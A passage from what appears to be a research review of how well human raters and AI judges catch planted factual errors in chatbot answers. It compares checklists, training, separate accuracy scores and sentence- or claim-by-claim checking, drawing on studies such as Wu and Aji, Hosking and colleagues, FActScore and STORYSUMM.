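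Students working on the earlier version made an average of 17 edits each. Most of the edits had nothing to do with the planted errors, and some were for clarity or creativity. The instruction to change anything "inaccurate or problematic" may have encouraged this. Instructions for raters should probably say that only false statements count, or raters may spend their time on style.

### Checklists and assigned scenarios

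A checklist could help raters who know how to verify a claim but don't think to do it, though the evidence for this is weak. Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical research, examined trials in which journals emailed peer reviewers to remind them of the items on reporting checklists. Across two studies with 421 manuscripts, the reminders probably had little or no effect on how completely the papers reported their methods and results. The studies measured completeness rather than the number of errors caught, so a checklist might do better in a test of error detection.

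Software engineers have made a more direct comparison. Reviewers often inspect a program's requirements specification, which sets out what the program must do, before anyone writes the program. Porter, Votta and Basili (1995) had 48 graduate students in computer science, in 16 teams of three, inspect two specifications with known faults. Some students read without guidance and others used a checklist. The rest each received a scenario, a procedure for finding one class of fault, so that team members searched for different things.

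Students with a checklist found no more faults than those without guidance. Students with scenarios found more than either group. They were better at finding the faults their own scenario covered, and no worse at finding others. The last result is reassuring, because someone told to look for one kind of mistake might easily overlook the rest.

The difference is probably that a checklist tells everyone to watch for many things at once without explaining how to find them, while a scenario gives each reader one job and a method. In a rating protocol, one rater might compare every number in an answer with every other mention of the same quantity, while a second checks that each cause comes before its effect. This is harder to arrange than a checklist because several people must read each answer. The gain on technical specifications may also not recur with chatbot answers. Readers can find many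 faults in a specification by comparing one requirement with another, but a scenario won't help a rater find a false date that nothing else in the answer contradicts, unless the rater knows the right date or can look it up.

In a planted-error test, the person who writes the scenarios should not also choose the errors. Otherwise, the scenarios may point raters to the errors, as one of Alharbi's prompts did for AI reviewers.

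### Training people on flawed manuscripts

Godlee and colleagues (1998) sent 420 medical journal reviewers a paper with eight planted weaknesses. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two. Neither knowing who had written the paper nor having to sign their reports made a significant difference to how many weaknesses reviewers found. Requiring raters to sign their verdicts may therefore not improve detection.

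The largest test of training took place at the *BMJ*, a general medical journal. Schroter, Black and colleagues randomly assigned reviewers to a workshop, a self-taught package or no training (*Effects of training on quality of peer review*, 2004). Over the course of the study, each reviewer was sent the same three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors of method. In a later analysis of the same trial, Schroter, Black and colleagues counted the errors that the 607 reviewers found (*What errors do peer reviewers detect*, 2008). Between 418 and 522 people reviewed each paper, according to *Keep calm and carry on*, a critique of scientific publishing.

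Reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors before training, 2.71 on the second paper and 3.0 on the third. According to ASAPbio, a non-profit group that promotes open peer review, both trained groups found significantly more major errors than the untrained group at first, but the advantage was no longer apparent six months later. Schroter and colleagues describe the effect of training as slight.

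Training did not make reviewing noticeably slower. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a review of randomised trials, reports average times of 117 minutes with training and about 109 without, a difference that was not statistically reliable. With or without training, reviewers spent nearly two hours on a paper and missed about two-thirds of its major errors, though they may have left some out deliberately. A reviewer who has already found a fatal flaw has little reason to list eight more, and one who noticed a lesser problem may have decided it wasn't worth mentioning.

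The *BMJ* trial was also a weak test of what a company might do with its raters, because the self-taught package concentrated on what editors want from reviewers, which includes much besides finding errors. Other trials in the same review tested feedback by sending reviewers the editor's rating of their report, but a rating doesn't show which errors they missed. Across four trials of training, mentoring and feedback, with 616 reviewers, the quality of reports did not improve, although results varied widely between studies. Cochrane's broader review of ten studies concluded that training may slightly improve error detection.

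More specific feedback would show raters each planted error soon after they missed it. Kamas and colleagues did something similar in their trivia experiments by showing participants the correct response after every question. Participants still answered between 24% and 33% of the distorted questions as if they were sound. Because everyone received the feedback, the experiments didn't measure how many errors people would have missed without it. Raters who check facts with a search engine may improve more with practice, because they can learn how to search as well as to doubt what they read.

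### Better discrimination or more flagging

Warnings and emphasis seem mainly to make people more willing to object. An instruction to mark or correct false statements probably also helps them tell true from false, at least for facts they already know. The evidence for this distinction comes from how people treat correct material.

Kamas and colleagues had 27 students study the facts behind trivia questions before answering them. Some of the study sentences capitalised the word that the question might later distort, as in "NOAH took two animals of each kind". Students caught 75% of the distorted questions with the capitals and 70% without them, but they also rejected more of the sound questions (about 4% compared with 3%). On these averages, d′ is about 2.4 in both conditions. Kamas and colleagues concluded that the capitals had changed students' threshold for rejecting a question but not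 their ability to detect distortions. Their sensitivity measure did not differ significantly between conditions, but with only 27 students, a modest improvement might have gone undetected. The shift in threshold was not quite significant either.

Making text harder to read has a similar effect. *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions* describes two experiments in which a difficult font helped people notice misleading questions but also reduced their correct answers to questions that weren't misleading. The font made them less willing to trust the first answer that came to mind, whether or not it was right. Readers of stories who had been warned showed the same general caution. How often people encounter errors may matter more than what they are told to expect. In *Memory and the Moses illusion*, participants caught more distortions when they were more common.

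By contrast, the instruction to correct errors seems to have done more than make Rapp's readers suspicious. Their wrong judgments fell by 11 percentage points after false claims and rose by less than one point after true claims, whereas suspicion alone should have made them doubt true claims too. The result for highlighting is less clear, because wrong judgments fell by seven points after false claims and rose by three after true ones, though chance could explain the rise. The marks also suggest that readers could tell false claims from true ones. Across both groups, they marked about 66% of the false claims and 9% of the true ones, for a d′ of roughly 1.8. Without the same figures for people who received no instruction, it is unclear how much of that skill the instruction added.

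The manuscript trials don't show whether training helped reviewers understand papers' flaws or just made them harsher. Trained reviewers at the *BMJ* found more major errors for a time, but they also became more likely to recommend rejection. Since every test paper had nine major errors, rejecting it was reasonable either way. Porter, Votta and Basili's detection rates have the same limitation, because a reader with a scenario may also report more faults that aren't there. Sending some of the *BMJ* reviewers the original papers, without the planted errors, would have shown whether the trained ones also objected more to sound research.

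## Scoring accuracy separately from helpfulness

Better instructions may help raters notice errors, but a rater who notices one can still give the answer a high overall score because they like the rest of it. A developer can instead ask for a *separate accuracy score*, which rates factual correctness apart from helpfulness or language. Raters then have no reason to let other merits make up for an error, and those who might have ignored the facts have to form some opinion on whether the answer is true. In experiments so far, this has helped an AI judge much more than it has helped human raters.

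### How one overall score hides errors

When an answer gets a single score, its length, detail and fluency can offset a false statement. In an example from Wu and Aji, GPT-4 compared two answers about resolving conflicts at work. The longer one recommended the "Ollivander Method", a trust-building ritual for finding a magical solution. The shorter one was factually correct but had some English mistakes. GPT-4 remarked that Ollivander seemed to come from Harry Potter, then chose the longer answer because it was more detailed. Someone who saw only the verdict couldn't tell that GPT-4 had noticed anything wrong.

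People also give little weight to factual errors when they score a text overall. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had crowd workers check 900 texts, most of them written by language models, for ten kinds of error. Different workers scored the same texts from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. A refusal to answer lowered the overall score most, while factual errors lowered it much less. Training a model on those overall scores would have penalized factual errors only lightly.

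Length also affects ratings. Across all of Wu and Aji's comparisons, the longer answer won 57% of the time with crowd workers, 52% with experts and 68% with GPT-4, although long and short answers contained the same kinds of mistake.

Asking about accuracy separately should stop raters from trading errors against other merits. It may not stop the *halo effect*, in which a rater's general impression influences their ratings of specific qualities. A rater who likes an answer's tone may believe that its facts are right, and the accuracy score then duplicates the overall score. Language models show a similar bias. According to *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), telling a model that a famous investor or entrepreneur backed a business plan shifted its ratings of the plan by 12 to 13 percentage points.

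Hosking and colleagues found signs of a halo effect in people. They showed some workers an answer that the model had written for a different question. Such an answer should be about as accurate as any other from the same model, and the instructions told workers to judge facts regardless of the question, giving the example of an answer that is correct but irrelevant. The workers rightly marked the mismatched answers as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors in them. Hosking and colleagues suspect that workers decided early that the answer was bad and then assumed it contained mistakes. The halo effect led to more false alarms in this test, but it would more likely cause workers to miss a single false date in a well-written answer.

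### Confident wording

An answer's tone can also affect a separate accuracy rating. In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues had five models answer in different styles, including a cautious and an authoritative one, without telling the raters. Crowd workers marked whether each answer contained a factual error, and the three researchers carefully checked 300 of the answers themselves to estimate how many actually contained one.

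| Style | Answers with a factual error, by the researchers' count | Answers in which crowd workers reported one | Crowd reports as a share of the researchers' count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 12.5% | 7.1% | 57% |
| No style requested | 20.3% | 4.3% | 21% |
| Authoritative | 24.6% | 2.2% | 9% |

The last column shows the highest detection rate the workers could have achieved, assuming all their reports were correct. The authoritative answers had the most errors by the researchers' count, and the workers reported the fewest in them. The exact percentages are uncertain, because 300 answers in five styles leave only about 60 per style, and the researchers knew what they were testing. The cautious answers also tended to be shorter and make fewer claims, which may have made their errors easier to find. But the gap between 57% and 9% is wide, and it is in the direction a halo effect would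 produce.

These workers answered a separate question about facts, with instructions to check Wikipedia or Google. They received £0.60 for each pair of answers, at a median rate of more than £13 an hour, so a typical worker spent less than about 2 minutes 50 seconds looking for seven kinds of error in two answers. Few can have checked much in that time. A separate accuracy question can't do much to improve detection if raters answer it from a general impression.

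### Wu and Aji's experiment

Wu and Aji tested separate accuracy scores on answers with planted errors. They chose 40 general questions, such as how to deal with stress, and left out mathematics, programming and creative writing. GPT-4 wrote 12 kinds of answer to each question. Six kinds were about 100 words long:

- a correct answer
- an answer with one minor factual error
- an answer with about three minor factual errors
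- an answer with about three major factual errors
- a factually correct answer with spelling mistakes
- a factually correct answer with bad grammar

The other six kinds were the same except that they were about 50 words long. Minor errors were mainly made-up names and wrong numbers. Major errors were false claims or bad suggestions. For example, one answer about stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a mixture of flute playing and yoga. Wu and Aji read all the answers and edited those in which GPT-4 hadn't made the requested mistakes.

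Twelve kinds of answer make 66 pairs. Showing each pair in both orders for all 40 questions gave 5,280 comparisons, split among 377 American crowd workers. For each comparison, a worker had to wait at least 20 seconds before choosing the better answer or a tie. Wu and Aji also recruited 20 people with master's degrees from English-speaking countries, whom they call experts, and gave them two tutorials. Each expert judged ten comparisons in about 20 minutes, for a sample of 200. The language models GPT-4 and Claude-1 also served as judges.

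Besides the single verdict, Wu and Aji collected separate verdicts on three qualities. Accuracy covered factual correctness and logical consistency, helpfulness covered relevance and depth, and language covered clarity, grammar and tone. They calculated separate Elo ratings for each quality.

The Elo formula given earlier turns the gap between two ratings into an expected score, which is roughly the chance of winning, with a tie counted as half a win. In the crowd workers' single verdicts, short correct answers had a rating of 970 and long answers with several major errors had 1,025. The expected score of the short correct answer is therefore

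1 / (1 + 10^((1025 − 970)/400)) = 0.42.

Crowd workers would therefore be slightly more likely to prefer the answer with major errors. The table below shows the same calculation for other pairs. In each cell, the first figure comes from the single verdict and the second from the accuracy verdict.

| Expected score of the first answer against the second | Crowd workers | Experts | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
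| Short correct v. long with several major errors | 42% → 40% | 69% → 61% | 79% → 89% |
| Short correct v. long with one minor error | 35% → 41% | 35% → 43% | 14% → 55% |
| Long correct but ungrammatical v. long with several major errors | 49% → 48% | 78% → 66% | 37% → 78% |
| Long correct v. long with one minor error | 52% → 54% | 54% → 63% | 60% → 61% |
| Long correct v. long with several major errors | 59% → 54% | 83% → 78% | 97% → 91% |
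| Long correct v. short correct | 67% → 63% | 68% → 69% | 90% → 56% |

The last row is a check for the halo effect. Both answers are correct, so length should make no difference to accuracy, and the expected score is 50%. GPT-4 came close to 50% when it judged accuracy, although it had heavily preferred the long answer in its single verdict. Crowd workers and experts still favoured the long answer about as much as before. They may have taken detail as a sign of accuracy, or they may have answered a question about accuracy with their general preference.

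For GPT-4, scoring accuracy separately also removed most of the penalty for bad grammar. When it gave a single verdict, GPT-4 favoured a grammatical answer with several major errors over a correct but ungrammatical one. When it judged accuracy separately, it favoured the correct answer. But it became no better at telling a correct answer from a flawed one of the same length and style. Compared with the single verdict, separate scoring barely changed the correct answer's expected score against an answer with one minor error, and lowered it against an answer with several major errors. The gain came from giving less weight to length and grammar, and there is no sign that GPT-4 noticed more errors.

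Scoring accuracy separately barely helped crowd workers. They favoured the long answer with several major errors over the short correct one whether they judged overall quality or accuracy. Across the 12 kinds of answer, the correlation between their accuracy and helpfulness ratings was 0.93, calculated from the published Elo figures, compared with 0.94 for experts and 0.69 for GPT-4. Some overlap is reasonable, since a false answer is less helpful, but differences in length should have made the two scores differ more.

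In one case, the experts rated long answers with several major errors as slightly more helpful than short correct ones, but clearly less accurate. A single score would have combined these two judgments.

### What the expert sample allows

The 200 expert comparisons are enough to show large differences. Wu and Aji justify the number by noting that the US Chess Federation considers 25 games enough to assess a player, and that each kind of answer appeared in at least 28 comparisons. Experts clearly preferred correct answers to ones of the same length with several major errors, and their preference was stronger than crowd workers'.

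The sample is too small to show whether the separate score helped or harmed the experts' judgment. Each kind of answer took part in about 33 comparisons on average, so a 50% win rate would have a margin of error of about 17 percentage points either way. The fall from 69% to 61% in the first row of the table and the rise from 54% to 63% for a single minor error could both easily be chance. Any two kinds of answer were compared with each other only about three times on average, so their percentages mostly reflect how each did against the other kinds. The crowd workers' results are less subject to chance because each kind took part in 880 comparisons.

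Even with a larger sample, there would be some doubt about what the accuracy verdicts measured. GPT-4 wrote each version of an answer from scratch, so the correct and flawed versions differed in more than the errors. The example of an answer with minor errors recommends ten hours' sleep and meditation guided by "John Zen", both of which a rater could see as harmless advice. The experts also had no particular expertise in the topics, and two minutes per comparison left them little time to look anything up.

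The models date from 2023, so GPT-4's percentages are weak evidence about current AI judges. The human results have probably remained more relevant, although chatbots now usually write longer answers and are less likely to invent something as implausible as Floga. Both changes would probably make errors harder to spot.

### Asking one question at a time

Human raters in Wu and Aji's study judged accuracy, helpfulness and language on a single form. GPT-4 judged each in a separate request, which may explain part of its advantage. Wu and Aji checked this for GPT-4 by also asking it for all three verdicts at once.

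Other qualities influenced GPT-4's accuracy verdict more when it judged everything together than when it judged accuracy alone. A short correct answer had an expected score of 39% against a long one with one minor error when GPT-4 judged everything together, and 55% when it judged accuracy alone. A long ungrammatical answer without factual errors had an expected score of 31% against a grammatical one with several minor errors, compared with 54% when accuracy was judged alone. When the long answer had several major errors, the short correct answer's expected score was almost the same either way (88% and 89%). Asking about accuracy separately seems to matter most when the error is small enough for other qualities to outweigh it.

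Wu and Aji did not run this comparison on people, so their crowd workers used only the procedure that worked less well for GPT-4. Rating accuracy alone might have improved the workers' results, but it might not have, because a more focused question is little help to a person who doesn't know the relevant facts. GPT-4 already had many of those facts from its training.

An older experiment compared joint and separate questions with human raters, although without planted errors. *RankME* (Novikova, Dušek and Rieser, 2018) used short texts that three computer systems generated from structured lists of facts. Crowd workers rated 100 texts from each system for informativeness (whether the text conveyed all the useful facts), naturalness and overall quality. In one version they rated all three together, and in another they rated each in a separate task.

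On an ordinary six-point scale, separating the tasks lowered the correlation between naturalness and overall quality from 0.54 to about zero, but raised the correlation between informativeness and overall quality from zero to 0.54. Novikova and colleagues attributed this to what the raters could see, since those who rated only naturalness did not see the list of facts, while those who rated informativeness or overall quality did. Separate questions may therefore keep scores independent mainly when raters also see different material. The competition reported in *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (2019) also hid the facts from people who rated naturalness.

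Splitting the tasks also changed how much workers agreed, but it didn't reliably improve agreement about content. Novikova and colleagues measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and near 0 when they don't agree at all. On the six-point scale, agreement rose from 0.02 to 0.41 for overall quality but fell from 0.93 to 0.78 for informativeness, the criterion closest to accuracy. When workers instead scored competing texts relative to one another, agreement on informativeness rose from 0.72 to 0.82.

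A developer could have one group rate only the accuracy of chatbot answers and another rate only their helpfulness. The accuracy group could have reference material that the other group doesn't need. At least two people would have to read each answer, and nobody has shown that splitting the ratings this way helps raters catch more planted errors.

If a developer also needs an overall score, raters should probably give it after checking for errors. Hosking and colleagues compared overall scores from workers who had checked for a list of specific errors with scores from workers who had not seen the list. The scores from those who had checked were more closely related to almost every type of error. Checking first seems to give errors more weight in the overall score, though it may not help raters find more of them. The developer still has to keep the accuracy score separate, because averaging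 it with helpfulness would again let detail make up for errors.

### Finer rubrics, agreement and time

A more detailed rubric (a written scoring guide) splits quality into more criteria or defines each one more closely, but raters don't always use the criteria to make finer distinctions. In *HelpSteer* (2023), a collection of human ratings of AI answers, correctness and helpfulness scores had a correlation of 0.85. Raters may have let their judgment of one quality influence their score for the other, which is called a halo effect, or helpful answers may really have been more correct. Planted errors could show which explanation is right, because an experimenter can make an answer less accurate without changing its length or style.

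Raters can judge criteria independently in some tasks. *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics* (2021) examined existing human scores from several text-generation tasks and found low or moderate correlations between most criteria. For image captions, the correlation between thoroughness and correctness was 0.41, though the measure used usually gives lower values than the one in *HelpSteer*. Captions are short, and raters can check them against the picture at a glance, which they can't do with a long answer about history or medicine.

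Medical raters also often disagree about accuracy when it has its own score. In *MATRI* (2026), three professionals rated a chatbot's answers on maternal health. Their average weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more, was 0.45 for correctness and 0.14 for communication quality. In *A Benchmark for Long-Form Medical Question Answering* (2024), pairs of doctors chose the more correct of two answers. They agreed 36% to 49% of the time, depending on the batch, compared with 25% to 42% expected by chance, which works out to kappas of 0.07 to 0.27. Doctors choosing between two mostly correct answers may disagree because the difference is small, so low agreement here doesn't necessarily mean they missed errors.

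Higher agreement between raters doesn't prove that they detect more errors either. In *HelpSteer2* (2024), kappa for correctness was 0.47 at first, about the same as for helpfulness. It rose to 0.72 after quality controls that included collecting up to five ratings per answer and keeping the three that agreed most. If four raters miss a false date and the fifth catches it, this rule discards the only rating that reflects the error.

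In *CQA-Eval*, Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested a more detailed rubric on experts. Six physicians rated 300 answers to patients' questions for correctness, relevance and how well they communicated risks, using a guide that defined each criterion and gave examples. A third of the answers came from doctors and the rest from GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B. When judging whole answers, the physicians took an average of 239 seconds per answer. Their agreement was 0.74 for correctness, 0.71 for relevance and 0.24 for risks, on a form of kappa that assumes guessing raters would use every label equally often.

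The correctness scores still seem to have reflected something besides correctness. On a scale from 0 to 1, the physicians gave the doctors' answers 0.78 and the two models' answers 0.92 and 0.93. But when they judged the doctors' answers one sentence at a time, the score rose to 0.99. Bologna and colleagues suspect that raters of whole answers marked the doctors down for being brief, even though correctness had its own score. The raters may instead have objected to what the doctors left out, which no single sentence would reveal. These were natural answers without planted errors, so we can't tell from the scores how many mistakes either method caught.

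Finer rubrics usually take longer per answer. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023), workers marked irrelevant material, factual errors and missing information in one answer per question, using reference passages to check the facts. In a separate task, workers compared four answers per question in pairs. Both tasks took about six minutes per question, so the detailed marking took about four times as long per answer. Workers agreed more on each type of error than on which answer was better. The paper's explanation is that the error types were defined more concretely, but the extra time per answer may also have helped.

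## Checking an answer sentence by sentence or claim by claim

Even when accuracy has its own score, raters can base that score on a general impression of the whole answer. Claim-by-claim checking makes this harder. Someone splits the answer into sentences or single factual claims, and raters judge each one. Raters who liked the first few paragraphs still have to check the last one, which matters because later claims tend to be less reliable. In *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023), fact-checkers labelled every claim in short biographies written by three AI systems, and all three systems made more errors towards the end.

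Raters who check an answer sentence by sentence or claim by claim agree with each other more and probably catch more of the obvious errors. They still miss many subtle ones, and checking takes much longer.

### How the procedure works

Wang, Gangi Reddy and colleagues (2023), in *Factcheck-Bench*, divide the checking of an AI answer into eight steps, some of which are for correcting it. A protocol that only has to find errors can use five:

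1. Split the answer into sentences, and each sentence into claims that state one fact.
2. Rewrite each claim so that someone who hasn't read the answer can understand it, replacing words such as "it" and "there" with what they refer to.
3. Set aside opinions and questions, and judge each remaining claim as true or false.
4. Write a short reason for every claim judged false.
5. Combine the verdicts into a result for the whole answer.

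Suppose a chatbot's answer about the seasons contains this invented paragraph:

> January is a summer month in Australia. This is because the Earth is closest to the Sun in early January. The days there get shorter from January to June.

The planted error is the cause given for Australia's summer. The Earth really is closest to the Sun in early January, but Australia has summer then because the Southern Hemisphere is tilted towards the Sun. The table shows a careful and a careless way to split the paragraph, and the verdicts that a well-informed rater in Europe might give.

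| Careful split | Verdict | Careless split | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| January is a summer month in Australia | True | January is a summer month in Australia | True |
| The Earth is closest to the Sun in early January | True | The Earth is closest to the Sun in early January | True |
| January is a summer month in Australia because the Earth is closest to the Sun then | False | (no claim about the cause) | None |
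| In Australia, the days get shorter from January to June | True | The days get shorter from January to June | False |

With the careful split, the rater marks the third claim as false and might explain that the Earth's tilt causes the seasons. Without that explanation, the mark would not show whether the rater had found the planted error or wrongly believed that the Earth is closest to the Sun in July.

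The careless split removes the planted error, because each half of the sentence is true and no claim connects them. The rater can judge both halves correctly and still miss the error. The rater also raises a false alarm on the last claim, which has lost the condition "in Australia" and is false in Europe. Losing a condition can also hide an error. If the answer had wrongly said that Australian days get longer from January to June, a claim without "Australian" would have looked true to the same rater.

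### Combining the verdicts

The simplest way to combine verdicts is to average them. Min and colleagues calculate the FActScore of an answer as

FActScore = supported claims / all claims.

The careful split above scores 3/4, or 75%. In a biography with 35 claims, one false claim lowers the score only to 97%. An average is useful for comparing models that make many mistakes, but a single planted error in a long answer barely changes it.

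A stricter rule accepts a text only if every claim in it holds. Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026), in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, use it to combine automatic verdicts on the claims in a sentence. One detected error is enough to reject the text, but so is one false alarm, and splitting the text into more claims makes a false alarm more likely. In their tests, the average number of claims ranged from 1.66 to 22.92, depending on the splitting program. A rater who wrongly flags 3% of correct claims, independently of each other, would reject about 5% of error-free texts with 1.66 claims and 50% of those with 22.92. Anyone comparing two protocols therefore has to split answers the same way for both or report false alarms per claim as well as per answer.

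Requiring two of three independent raters to flag the same claim reduces wrong rejections of clean answers. At the same 3% rate of false flags per claim, wrong rejections would fall from about 60% to 8% for answers with 30 claims. The rule also discards any planted error that only one rater noticed.

### What splitting can lose

Automatic splitting often produces the faults in the careless example. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VERIFACT*, used SAFE, an automatic fact-checking program, to split answers that two language models had given to 14 real user prompts. Four people examined the 451 claims and found that 12.68% were incomplete. Of the incomplete claims, 51% had lost a condition, 38% had an unclear reference, and 6% made a comparison without saying what they were comparing. The program extracted an average of 24.5 claims per answer and dropped an average of 1.24 relations, such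 as a cause or an order of events.

In one example, an answer explained what would happen to the price of gold if demand for gold jewellery disappeared. SAFE extracted the claim that the price could drop by 20–50% or more, but left out the condition. It also left out the causal link in the answer, so a rater who saw only the extracted claims couldn't have caught an error in that link.

Liu and colleagues tried to repair such claims by having three language models look for gaps, then rewrite faulty ones or add missing ones. This left 19.2% fewer incomplete claims than the best earlier method and reduced missing relations by 37%, so most of the losses remained. Magomere and colleagues tried to prevent the losses by having their model identify relations, such as cause, time and comparison, before splitting a sentence. People who reviewed the resulting claims rated them highly, but neither study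 tested whether better splitting helps human raters catch errors.

People can correct a program's division of an answer into claims. Annotators for Min and colleagues started from claims extracted by InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model. They divided the claims further in 18% of cases and merged them in 34%, so InstructGPT's claims were more often too fine than too coarse.

In a planted-error test, the experimenter should check whether each error is still present after the answer is split into sentences or claims. An error lost in the split should still count as a miss for the protocol, because the same loss would occur in ordinary use. Excluding it from the test would make claim-by-claim checking look better than it is.

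Judging whole sentences avoids most of these losses, but a sentence can mix true and false claims. Min and colleagues found that sentences in biographies written by ChatGPT contained 4.4 claims on average, and that 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported claims. A rater may approve such a sentence because most of it is right, much as people accept the Moses question because most of it fits.

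A compromise is to highlight one clause at a time and leave the rest of the text in view. *LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) did this for summaries of long documents. Raters can use the surrounding text to see what "it" refers to, so nobody has to rewrite the clause. They could still miss a false connection between two clauses if they rate each one separately.

### How many errors sentence checking finds

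The most informative comparison of protocols uses natural errors in summaries of short stories. For *STORYSUMM*, Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues (2024) had three language models each summarise 32 stories from Reddit. The stories averaged 767 words and the 96 summaries 139 words, so raters could read everything. The raters judged whether each summary was faithful to its story, meaning that it neither misrepresented the story nor added anything unsupported. This requires careful reading but little outside knowledge.

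Subbiah and colleagues checked the summaries in three ways:

- Three freelancers from the online marketplace Upwork judged each sentence and explained any error they found. A summary failed if at least two of them marked the same sentence.
- Three of the researchers, who had experience in this kind of evaluation, each gave one verdict on every summary. They then discussed their disagreements until they reached a joint verdict.
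- Three other freelancers read possible errors that GPT-4 had suggested, wrote whether they agreed with each one, and then gave one verdict on the summary.

The freelancers who judged sentences had a kappa of 0.85, which researchers usually take as a sign of reliable labels. They failed 35 of the 96 summaries. The experts failed 43, including 19 that the freelancers had passed, and passed 11 that the freelancers had failed.

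The sentence checkers and the experts had each found errors that the other group missed, so Subbiah and colleagues built an expanded reference. They included every error that either group had found, plus those from the group with AI suggestions that held up on review. By this reference, 60 summaries were flawed and 36 were faithful. They called a flawed summary "easy" if all three groups had judged it flawed and "hard" otherwise.

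| Protocol | Easy cases caught (of 20) | Hard cases caught (of 40) | All flawed summaries caught | Faithful summaries wrongly failed (of 36) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freelancers judging each sentence | 20 | 15 | 58% | 0, by construction |
| Experts giving one verdict after discussion | 20 | 23 | 72% | 0, by construction |
| Freelancers shown suggested errors | 20 | 30 | 83% | about 15 |

The reference counted everything the freelancers and experts reported as a real error, so the zeros in the last column don't show that they were accurate. The perfect scores on easy cases are also automatic, since a case was easy only if every group had caught it. Only the hard cases and the 15 or so false alarms in the last row are useful for comparing the protocols. Freelancers who saw suggested errors caught twice as many hard cases as those who judged each sentence, but they also failed about 42% of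 the faithful summaries.

The detection rates are probably too high for all three groups, because the reference leaves out any error that nobody found. The overlap between two groups gives a rough estimate of how many summaries were flawed. The experts failed 24 of the 35 summaries that the sentence checkers had failed, or 69%. If the experts caught the same share of all flawed summaries, the 43 they failed would imply a total of about 63. The true number is probably higher, because both groups catch obvious errors more easily than subtle ones.

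The experts were more experienced and motivated than the freelancers, and they discussed their answers, so their higher count doesn't show that one verdict per summary works better than checking each sentence. Before the discussion, all three experts agreed on only 46% of the labels.

Subbiah and colleagues report a fairer comparison in an appendix, where four Upwork freelancers gave a single verdict on each of 33 of the summaries. Single verdicts caught 12 of the 25 flawed summaries, and sentence checking caught 15. The entire difference was in the ten easy cases, of which single verdicts caught seven and sentence checking caught all ten. Each protocol caught five of the 15 hard cases, and neither wrongly flagged any of the eight faithful summaries.

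This is only weak evidence for sentence checking. A difference of three summaries could easily be due to chance, and the reference favoured the sentence checkers because it included all their findings. The pattern is still plausible, because someone who has to judge every sentence is less likely to miss a plain contradiction but may not understand a subtle passage any better.

Subbiah and colleagues found that easy errors tended to concern the main events, while hard ones often involved small details or slight changes of meaning. The sentence checkers missed one error in a summary of a story about Valentine's Day. The narrator says of a woman that "her heart was mine", then kills her and eats her heart. The summary said that he dreamed of finding love, which seems reasonable until the reader realises that he had meant to kill her all along. In another summary, a man turns a woman down and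 insults her, but in the story his husband insults her. Only the freelancers who saw GPT-4's suggestions caught that error.

The choice of raters may matter more than the unit they judge. Subbiah and colleagues asked raters for a single verdict on each summary. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, passed 97% of the summaries, while Upwork freelancers passed 64% and the researchers passed 45%.

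### Evidence from planted errors

Krishna and colleagues tested how well people detect planted errors when judging summaries clause by clause. They altered 50 clauses in human-written summaries of science-fiction stories by changing a name or adding a negation, and adjusted the rest of each summary so that it didn't give the error away. Raters saw these summaries and 50 unaltered ones, and marked whether the story supported the clauses. The raters were right 93% of the time.

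Raters of chatbot answers would probably do worse, because the raters in this experiment could check every claim against a story, and half of the summaries contained an error. Highlighting relevant passages in the story didn't improve accuracy, which was 92% whether a program or the researchers had chosen the passages. Krishna and colleagues didn't ask anyone to look for the same errors while judging whole summaries, so we can't tell from the experiment how much the clause-by-clause format contributed.

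The results also depended heavily on who did the work. In a qualification test where half the clauses were false, Upwork freelancers with professional writing experience were right 90% of the time, while Mechanical Turk workers were right 62% of the time. If misses and false alarms were equally common, those figures correspond to d′ values of about 2.6 and 0.6. Judging one clause at a time did not make up for poor or careless reading, even among Mechanical Turk workers with approval ratings above 90% and the platform's "Master's" qualification.

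The closest recent experiment, *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026), compared six ways of displaying a model's reasoning. The researchers showed 50 people GPT-5's solutions to arithmetic, factual question-answering and logic problems. The layouts included a plain sequence of steps, a plan followed by its execution, and a series of smaller problems. They planted one error, either a wrong calculation or a false premise, in each of 42 solutions. Participants had to find the error and say what kind it was.

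Participants preferred the layouts with plans and smaller problems, but the plain sequence of steps was better for finding errors. The preferred layouts also led to more false alarms on correct solutions. A company that chose its rating screen by asking raters which they liked could therefore choose a worse one.

The experiment doesn't show whether raters should judge an answer claim by claim. GPT-5 divided its own reasoning into steps as it solved each problem, whereas a rating protocol divides a finished answer for checking. The solutions were also short, averaging about four steps, and participants answered the same questions in every layout. Nobody seems to have planted errors in long AI answers and randomly assigned people to judge them whole or claim by claim.

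### Agreement between raters

Krishna and colleagues tested how closely raters agreed on 120 summaries of science-fiction stories and biomedical papers. Three people rated how faithful each whole summary was to its source, and three others judged it clause by clause. They averaged each rater's clause verdicts to give the summary a score out of 100, then measured how far apart the three raters' scores were.

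| Summaries | Spread of whole-summary ratings (standard deviation) | Spread of clause-by-clause scores (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Stories | 18.5 points | 6.8 points |
| Biomedical papers | 11.8 points | 7.3 points |
| Biomedical papers, with less copied wording | 11.7 points | 9.3 points |

Some of this improvement comes from averaging. If one of a summary's 30 clauses is false, a rater who catches the error gives the summary 97 and a rater who misses it gives it 100. A narrow spread between raters' scores helps a developer compare two models with few ratings, but it is weak evidence of whether raters catch a single mistake.

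Measuring agreement on individual clauses avoids this problem. The three raters gave the same verdict on 82% of the story clauses and 74% of the paper clauses. Their kappa, in a version for several raters, was 0.74 for the stories and 0.53 for the papers. The sentence checkers in *STORYSUMM* had a higher kappa, 0.85, but missed 25 of the 40 hard cases.

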